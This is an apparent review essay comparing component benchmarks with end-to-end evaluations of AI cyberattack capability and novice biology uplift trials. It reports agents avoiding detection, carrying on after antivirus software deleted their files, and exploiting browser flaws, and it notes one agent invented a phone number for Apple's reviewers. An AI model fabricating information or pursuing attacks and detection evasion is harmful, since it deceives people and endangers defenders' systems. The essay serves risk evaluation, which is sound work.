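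On the network track, the systems wasted many steps on machines with no weakness, where an experienced tester would have picked out the promising ones. They also neglected information they had already obtained. In one range, a company wiki contained login details that gave access to the next machine. Systems took over the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly, so the attack stopped there. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for this kind of work, failed on the same cases for much the same reason.

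Results varied a lot between attempts. In one run GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made tool against a service and failed, while in another it wrote its own program and took over the machine. The AI systems also set off traps and left warnings that a real defender might have noticed.

These failures fairly closely match the list of things that a puzzle gives away. But the researchers examined representative cases of failure on the networks and did not count how often each kind occurred, so it isn't clear which kind a developer would have to fix first.

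Similar problems turn up outside hacking. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, needed because it had forgotten where some login details were. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went on writing the app, the one part an ordinary coding benchmark would have tested.

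### Capabilities nobody thought to test

Unlike a component test, an open-ended task can reveal skills that the test's designer did not think of. During the web tests, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw, not among the 110 the researchers were looking for, in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. On the networks, some systems changed their approach and carried on after antivirus software deleted their files.

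Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can underrate AI systems as well as overrate them. An agent may fail a task because a website blocks it with a CAPTCHA or limits its requests. A tester watching one long run can clear such an obstacle by hand, but nobody can do that across hundreds of automated tasks. For early warning, Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best a system can do with a large budget and some help, because that level of performance may soon become cheap.

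Testing the whole system on a realistic task has drawbacks. One success is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed again. Results can vary more between runs than between models, so a handful of runs isn't enough to rank the models. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the system did on its own, unless the testers record every intervention.

### Both kinds of test side by side

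Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol on both component tasks and long attack scenarios. The model solved all 22 medium and hard component tasks at least once, with average success rates of 98% for simulated network attacks, 91% for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 56% for avoiding detection. It also solved 7 of 11 scenarios at least once, but succeeded in only 28% of attempts. It solved 19 of 197 challenges against real products, with no planted flaws and no indication of where to look. GPT-5.5 had also solved all 22 component tasks, so the two models tied on that count, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed a scenario that GPT-5.5 had not. The drop from 91% to 28% doesn't isolate the difficulty of linking steps together, because the scenarios may contain harder steps and the model was already weak at avoiding detection.

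Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, put five kinds of test into one suite: knowledge questions, privacy tasks, hacking puzzles, cyber ranges, and matches in which two AI teams attack each other's machines while defending their own. They work at Alias Robotics and entered two of the company's own models, alias0 and alias1, so comparisons that favour those models need some caution. They conclude that models are far better at answering questions about security than at applying that knowledge. Alias1, for example, scored 89% on one set of knowledge questions and 31% on the Cybench puzzles.

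But GPT-5 solved more of the range challenges (60%) than of the Cybench puzzles (28%), and so did alias1 (50% and 31%). The most likely explanation is that these ranges are fairly easy. One of them involves only three techniques, while Cybench includes puzzles that are difficult for professionals. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also used a different harness (the software around the model) for the ranges, so the scores don't show how much of the difference comes from the longer task rather than its difficulty or the harness.

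## Do component scores predict success in simulated network attacks?

Some testers have given the same models both short hacking tasks and a long simulated attack. Their results are better evidence than CAIBench's on whether component scores predict success in a realistic attack.

Models that score much higher on component tests have generally got further into simulated networks, but small differences in score often don't predict which model will get further. Once most scores approach 100%, the tests barely distinguish between models. Defenders most want to know how often a model will complete a whole attack, and even a precise component score is a poor guide to that.

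### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines across four subnetworks. The attacker starts with access to the network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete the range, or less than 40 minutes per step on average, while the longest of AISI's narrow tasks takes an expert 12 hours. Most steps must therefore be short by comparison, and much of the difficulty comes from finding them and completing so many in a row. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery.

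In April 2026, AISI published component and simulated-attack scores for Claude Mythos Preview. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level narrow tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Two simple forecasts based on the 73% score would both have been wrong. Expecting the model to complete the range 73% of the time would have overestimated its success rate by a factor of more than two. If a tester had instead treated 73% as the success rate for each of 32 independent steps, they would have underestimated the model, predicting one completion in about 24,000 attempts. The steps in the range are probably much easier than expert-level tasks, but the narrow score doesn't show how much easier.

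Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came largely from its three complete runs. Those runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in all and raised its average to 22. Its seven failed runs averaged only about 18 steps, not far above Opus 4.6's average of 16.

In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range because it got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary IT. AISI therefore did not conclude that the model couldn't attack industrial systems. A model could do very well on a component test of industrial skills and still fail this range for the same reason.

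In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Because the April tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the May results do not correct the April ones, and the 73% from April should not be paired with the 6 out of 10 from May.

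With ten attempts per model, chance also has a large effect on the results. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If two equally good models finished 9 of 20 attempts between them, they would split 6 to 3 or more unevenly over a third of the time. So the results on The Last Ones suggest but don't establish that the newer Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. The narrow suite was even less useful for comparing them, because both models could already complete nearly all of its longest tasks.

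### Equal on puzzles, unequal in a network

Component scores were more clearly misleading in AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks, but got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AISI doesn't count among the leading models for hacking. A tester relying on the narrow tasks would therefore have overestimated both open-weight models, and would probably have ranked DeepSeek V4-Pro above Sonnet 4.5.

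The difference in token budgets doesn't seem to explain this. The narrow tasks were capped at 2.5 million tokens and the range at 100 million, so the lower cap might have hidden an advantage that the closed models gain from longer runs. But when AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled. We can't tell from this record alone whether it lacked a hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. The two models' equal scores on the narrow tasks slightly favour the planning explanation, because a general lack of hacking skill should have shown up there too. But the next step may require a particular skill that Opus 4.6 has and GLM-5.2 lacks, and an average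 over 70 tasks could easily hide that difference. Testing the step where GLM-5.2 stalled on its own would help settle the question.

The software around the models may also have contributed to the gap. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A poorly suited harness probably hurts a model more in a long attack than in a short puzzle, so better software could remove some of the gap on the range. The comparison also uses few ranges, although AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its others.

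Models with equal component scores can differ widely in cost. At advertised prices, a run through the range costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could run the cheaper model around 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. The extra runs would make up for a low success rate but not for a rate of zero. A tester has to run the range many times to tell whether the rate is low or zero, because the average number of steps doesn't show how far the luckiest run might get.

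### A failed exploit test and a completed attack

The most striking mismatch involves Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The component test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model must turn each vulnerability into a working attack, passing several milestones on the way. The last and most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, while Kimi K3 reached it for none.

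Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of its 10 attempts. A tester who assumed that a model must achieve code execution on ExploitBench before it can take over a company network would have ruled this out. The Last Ones contains a deliberately planted route, and Kimi K3's success shows that this route doesn't require the kind of attack the model failed to build. A tester can still predict failure from a missing skill, but only after checking that the particular target requires that skill, which is much harder for a real network than for a range whose builders know every step.

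The order of the models was much more consistent across the two tests. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, because both earned credit for earlier milestones. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17. The leading American models were well ahead on both tests. They averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones, and the best two had finished it in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts.

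The component scores correctly placed Kimi K3 between GLM-5.2 and the leaders, but they didn't show that it had gone from never completing the attack to sometimes completing it. For a model with open weights, that change probably matters more than its rank, because an attacker can download the model and keep trying without the developer's knowledge.

### Irregular's three suites

In September 2026, Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, compared that model with GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives both models' results on the 22 single-skill challenges, the long attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) and the challenges against real products (FrontierCyber).

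| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skill: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single skill: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real systems, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are one to six percentage points lower than in Irregular's earlier report on the same model. Irregular doesn't explain the change, but whatever caused it could easily also produce a difference of a few points between two models. The number of scenarios also fell from 11 to 10, so the later figures are better for comparing the two models.

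GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the multi-stage scenarios. This difference would have been hard to predict from the single-skill tests. In two of the three skills, GPT-5.6 Sol already scored so close to the maximum that GPT-6 Astra could gain only 6 and 15 points. AISI found a larger difference on its harder Zero Energy range, which GPT-6 Astra solved in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved.

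A tester who counted only the challenges solved would even have wrongly concluded that GPT-6 Astra was slightly less dangerous than OpenAI's older models. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had each solved all 22 single-skill challenges at least once in the earlier report. GPT-6 Astra solved only 20. It never failed in the other two areas, so both of the challenges it missed must have been about avoiding detection.

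Avoiding detection was the only skill where scores still had plenty of room to rise, but they hardly changed. Weakness in this skill can't have been what held GPT-5.6 Sol back in the scenarios, at least not at the difficulty of the single-skill challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection but completed 59% of its scenario attempts, which would be impossible if every scenario required a step as hard as the average detection challenge. A component test can therefore miss progress because its scores are already near the maximum or because the progress didn't depend on the skill it measures.

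It is harder to say what did improve. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company builds each scenario from the decisions and constraints that attackers faced in real incidents. It arranges these as a tree of possible routes and constructs a new environment that no model can have seen in training. Some environments have monitoring tools that react to the attacker and simulated employees who may fall for a deception. A model has to choose a route, keep track of what each password unlocks, and recover when its assumptions about the network turn out to be wrong. GPT-6 Astra may be better at this sort of coordination.

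But it may also be a better hacker in ways that the single-skill suite missed because its tasks were too easy. FrontierCyber supports this explanation, because many of its challenges look like very hard component tests. In one, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine of a common browser and exploited it with the browser's protective sandbox switched off. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox, so the model had completed one difficult step of an attack. The new model's lead on challenges of this kind was about as large as in the multi-stage scenarios.

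This supports the defenders of component tests, who say that harder tasks can fix saturation. Most of the improvement didn't show up in scores on the single-skill suite, but it was clear on a harder suite that didn't simulate a whole attack. This fix may not last long, though, since GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular had classed as easy, up from 14%.

The results by difficulty also raise a doubt about methods that convert component scores into risk. Irregular sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges (39%) than on the medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any in the top category, so the labels have some predictive value. But Murray and colleagues' risk models rely on experts imagining an AI system that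 can solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and neither GPT model fits that description very well.

Irregular concludes from its experience that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk". The reason it gives is that models often do well on individual tasks and then fail to put them in sequence or to recover from their own mistakes, but this would mean that single-task scores overestimate the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 85% or more on two components but only 27% on the scenario. Component scores can still underestimate risk in another way, since they did not reflect most of the change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

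### From the first machine to the third

Jiang and colleagues' RangeBench, which uses chains of three machines, allows a more controlled comparison. A model's success rate on the first machine can serve as a rough component score for the whole chain. The table shows the models' results with full hints, alongside a forecast that assumes each machine is as hard as the first and that success on each is independent of success on the others.

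| Model | First machine | All three machines | Forecast from the first machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 9% |

Success rates on the first machine rank the four models in the same order as success rates on the whole chain, but they are about 20 percentage points higher. Multiplying the success rates for the individual machines gives forecasts that are too low. The error is worst for the weakest model, which finished the chain more than twice as often as forecast.

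The multiplication fails because the models did better at the second and third machines than at the first. Kimi K3, for example, took over the second machine in 87% of the runs that reached it, and the third in 87% of the runs that got that far. This may be because the model is cooperating and has understood the task in runs that get past the first machine, rather than because the later machines are easier. Jiang and colleagues count a refusal or an early end to the run as a failure, and a model that refuses to take part will do so at the start. This may have lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's results the most, since it typically stopped after 86 tool calls, compared with 138 or more for the others.

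In this benchmark, subtracting 20 points from each model's success rate on the first machine gives its success rate on the whole chain to within about two points. But without hints, the gap between the two rates was 31 points for Kimi K3. A tester can apparently calibrate a component score against an end-to-end test, but the calibration may hold only under the conditions of that test.

RangeBench is also an unusually favourable case for prediction, because the score on the first machine comes from the same runs as the score on the whole chain, and no run can finish the chain without completing the first machine. A separate component test would have a different target and often a different harness, and its score would have no built-in connection to the score on the whole chain.

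However, separate tests rank the open-weight models in the same order as RangeBench. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4-Pro on AISI's narrow tasks. Jiang and colleagues found the same order using their own networks and harness. This is better evidence that component scores rank models usefully, though it covers only three.

### Shortcuts and token budgets

Component tests and simulated attacks give mismatched results partly because component scores can count shortcuts as successes. A capture-the-flag task counts as solved when the model produces the hidden string, however it got there. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the recorded steps of six models on four collections of these tasks and separated genuine solutions from shortcuts. The models reached the stage of exploiting a weakness in 89% of genuine solutions but only 42% of shortcuts.

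The share of recoveries that relied on shortcuts varied a good deal between collections. On HTB, the median model recovered the string in 87% of runs, and 81% of those recoveries were genuine. On InterCode, it recovered the string in 79% of runs, and 64% of those recoveries were genuine. The rate of genuine solutions is therefore roughly 70% on HTB and 50% on InterCode, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 8 points by the usual score. On Cybench, which Murray and colleagues use in their risk models, only 62% of recoveries were genuine.

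Shortcuts can make component scores less predictive because a shortcut that works in a puzzle may not exist in a simulated network. A model that finds the string without carrying out the attack may fail when a network requires that attack as a later step. Two models with the same score could therefore perform quite differently in a simulated network. Testers can check for shortcuts by reading the records of each attempt, which is slow but much cheaper than building a network.

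Token budgets also affect how component scores relate to success in simulated attacks. According to AISI, no model could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that later finished most of their attempts. The same limit is generous for most narrow tasks. A tight budget can therefore make success in the range look impossible while component scores look high, and part of this gap will disappear when the tester allows more tokens.

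A calibration based on old models is also unreliable for new ones. AISI reports that until recently a larger budget rarely changed a model's results, because many models soon lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes or could not plan far enough ahead. Newer models make much better use of long runs. A formula that converted narrow scores into range results in 2025 would have reflected the older models' weaknesses, so it would probably have underestimated the models of 2026.

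Newer models can improve on average and still get worse at some tasks. In AISI's work on larger budgets, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If a realistic attack depends on one of those tasks, the newer model may fail where its predecessor would succeed, even if its overall score is better.

### How strong is the correlation?

No known study tests many models on both kinds of test and measures how closely the scores correlate. Jiang and colleagues come closest, with four models, but their two scores come from the same runs. The other comparisons each involve a handful of models and often report only which ones performed alike.

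A correlation measured on so few models is imprecise. Suppose that six models took both tests and their scores had a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.98. With 30 models, the same result would narrow the range to about 0.62 to 0.90. Running 30 models ten times each on The Last Ones would cost perhaps $25,000 if every run cost as much as one with Claude Opus 4.6. A government institute or a large developer could easily afford that.

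Component scores and range results could correlate strongly even if component scores were useless for comparing models of the same age, because models from 2023 would do badly on both tests and models from late 2026 would do well on both. A model's release date would also predict its range results fairly well. It would be more useful to know whether component scores improve on that prediction, and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro give reason to doubt that they do. Both models were further behind the leading closed models on the range than their narrow scores suggested.

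Correlation also measures only whether two scores rise and fall together. If every model completed a range a third as often as it solved puzzles, the correlation would be perfect, but a tester who used the puzzle score as a forecast would overestimate the completion rate threefold. To predict completion rates, a study would have to fit a formula on some models and then test it on others, preferably newer models attacking a range not used in the fitting.

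Testers already rely on such a correlation. CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one cyber score for each model, using a method inspired by item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams. In the theory's simplest form, each person has one ability level and each question has one difficulty level, and the difference between them determines the odds of a correct answer. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with a 10% chance of solving a task would have about a 53% chance after gaining 400 points.

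A single score makes sense if models that are better at one kind of hacking are usually better at the others. CAISI could draw on tasks from several areas for most models, but UK AISI and CAISI had only the 41 exploit tasks for Kimi K3, so they gave its score a wider margin of error. Such a margin normally covers the luck of a small sample, and may not allow for the possibility that writing browser exploits and moving through a company network are partly separate abilities. Kimi K3 had no successes at the top level of ExploitBench but completed The Last Ones once, which suggests that these abilities are partly separate.

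## Do high biology and hacking scores turn into results when people do the work?

On a cyber range, the harness runs whatever command the model writes, but in most laboratories a person has to do the work by hand. That person also has to decide what to ask the model, judge whether the answer is right and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. A test of the model alone leaves out this person, who is part of the assembled system.

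In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, as Luca Righetti recounts in an essay for METR (2026). Judging by that score, o3 could give a novice better advice than most specialists could. Several trials have since measured what novices did with such advice. With models from 2025, novices did much better on computer-based questions, but any gain in laboratory work or complete cyberattacks was too small or too uncertain to establish. Newer models have already made the hacking result outdated, and they may soon do the same to the laboratory result.

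### Eight weeks at the bench

At Active Site, a research non-profit, Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial. All 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The scientists who marked the work did not know who had used AI. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

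Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but had to work out for themselves how to use it and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, also gives the results for each task.

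| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extra) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row comes from only nine people, five without AI and four with it. Its P-value is 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI helped people finish, but it can't rule out that it did. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

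Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%).

The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The cell task came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of AI users passed it, compared with 63% of the others (P = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one of them could easily have reached this level by chance. AI users also passed the cell task about six days sooner.

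Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. This analysis was not part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it probably gives the best single estimate from the trial. The result is consistent with a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

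Partial progress also favoured the AI group. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed each of 21 steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes the fourth step of a task has normally completed the first three.

The table also shows that multiplying success rates can give a very poor forecast for people. Multiplying the three core success rates predicts a completion rate of 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the AI group, but the real rates were several times higher. This is partly because participants had to pass the cell task before they could try to produce the virus. The rest of the gap is probably because the same capable people tended to do well at everything.

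AI seems to have helped most with the cell task, which wasn't holding many people back, since more than half of the internet group completed it without AI. Only 12 people in the AI group completed the DNA task, so no more than 12 could have finished all three tasks, however much AI helped with the cells.

The trial also did not fully test the workflow from end to end. Participants did not carry the product of one task into the next, so "completing the workflow" meant passing three long tests separately. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials. In a real project, people would also have to connect the tasks and find a laboratory.

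### What the forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

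Virologists made the least accurate forecasts. Their median predictions were that 30% of novices would succeed without AI and 40% with it, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. But the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4 times, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate novices, with or without AI. To turn a benchmark score into a risk estimate, a tester needs to know the success rate without AI as much as the effect of AI, and experts disagreed widely about that rate before this trial.

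Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small given how surprising the results were, but it is sensible because novices with chatbots are only one of many possible causes of such an outbreak.

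When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. Few expected such a result soon. The median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in a repeat in 2030.

### The same generation of models on a screen

Novices gained much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and programming problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was roughly 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds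 ratio.

One of the eight was the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 had outscored 94% of experts. Novices scored 5% on this test without AI and 28% with AI, while experts with only the internet scored 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, AI raised novices' scores from 10% to 41%, again above the experts' 31%.

Both studies used the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on the benchmarks but raised success in the lab by an estimated 40%. However, the studies differed in their participants and in the precision of their results. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight benchmarks, although each person answered many questions both with and without AI.

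Even in on-screen tests, adding a person often made the system perform worse. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with access to several models scored 25%, so they would have done better by copying that model's answers. Most of them (83%) tried to check what the models told them, but a novice who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may reject the right one. People were badly overconfident both with and without AI. Those with AI who said they were completely certain averaged about 45%.

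Assisted novices clearly beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 28% against 21% for the best model alone. But Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that benchmark early because a few participants had found some of the questions online, so the result is weak evidence that people add to what the models can do alone.

AI made no measurable difference on the long virology design task, the part of the study closest to planning a whole project. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy to reveal a benefit, because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which participants could otherwise have used AI to find. They had also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help.

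### What the bench adds to the plan

The expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem, put it in technical language and included the facts that matter. A novice at the bench may not know which details are important enough to mention. A mistake early in an experiment may also stay hidden for days and waste all the work done since, whereas a wrong answer on a test loses only one mark.

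Some of the skill is also physical. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches more than reading about it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so a model could not have pointed out problems that those participants' photos would have shown. But neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at the cell task.

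The explanation that the models knew enough but the novices lacked the manual skill is at best half right. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, a research institute. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that needs no laboratory skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer.

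The success rate for AI users' hands-on work could be as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. In that count, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so most failures seemed to come from the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That leaves 29 people whose plan could have worked, of whom 12 succeeded.

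The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done had they chosen correctly, since people who did were probably more capable in general. Even so, about half of those who started had a plan that could not work, and Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models had often given them wrong advice. The internet group completed the DNA task about as often as the AI users, so the bad advice did not leave AI users clearly worse off than people using a search engine, but it did deprive them of help they might have had.

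Choosing pieces of DNA is a skill that a component test can measure. AISI had already found that models could retrieve the sequences they needed but struggled to join them in the right order. A tester who looked at that result would have been less surprised by the trial than one who looked at o3's troubleshooting score. Part of the gap between benchmark scores and lab results therefore came from relying on the wrong component. The rest came from the person, who had to get a correct answer out of the model and then act on it, which no test of the model alone would have shown.

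*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, tried to measure hands-on skill more directly. It gave employees with no laboratory experience a short, routine exercise and compared those using an AI reasoning model with those using only the internet. The results leaned towards AI, but each group had only five people. Even if four of the five AI users and only one of the others had succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 10% of the time. The pilot is more useful for learning how to run such studies, which can take months to plan, than as a second estimate of the effect.

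### Novices and chatbots against three attack chains

Hacking needs no physical skill, so chatbots might be expected to help more with it than with biology. RAND tested this in a trial for the UK's AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people tried to complete three attack chains from start to finish. Half of them could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

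The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. This fits other studies' finding that AI helps the least skilled most, but RAND calls its own evidence for this limited.

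Most of the novices' gain came on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think that AI gave beginners some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, and helped less with the later stages. Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was significant. Counting only people who finished can also distort the comparison. If AI helps slower people finish when they would otherwise have given up, the average time with AI can look worse than it should.

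*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study named after slang for hackers who rely on other people's programs, supports the same conclusion. In 101 attempts by 38 novices at eight hacking tasks, those who had code written by AI got nearly one step further on average.

So in both fields AI helped novices get further, but it didn't clearly increase the number who finished. Whether that counts as dangerous depends on the threat model. Getting one step further may not help an attacker who has one chance and must complete every stage, but it could matter a good deal if thousands of beginners are trying, or if they can hand their work over to someone more skilled.

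Refusals also held people back. Models declined requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. The trial therefore measured models together with their safeguards, unlike the Active Site trial, where the classifiers were off. A determined attacker with an open-weight model might face fewer refusals.

### Newer models

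The most serious objection to all these trials is that their models are old, and in hacking the objection has proved correct. RAND repeated the same challenges with newer models in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026). The Claude Code harness, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The people in the earlier trial had up to eight hours.

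Sperisen and colleagues used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process froze. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do what novices and technical people with chatbots could not. They didn't test this on novices, but a novice would have so little left to do that it's hard to see where most would fail. One model used progress that another had left on a target, so at least one solution was easier than it should have been.

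The models were newer, and they also acted for themselves instead of advising a person who then typed the commands. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that removing the person accounts for some of the improvement. A trial of people with chatbots measures how well a beginner can act on a model's advice. Once the model can act on its own, as it does on AISI's ranges, that ability no longer limits what the beginner can achieve.

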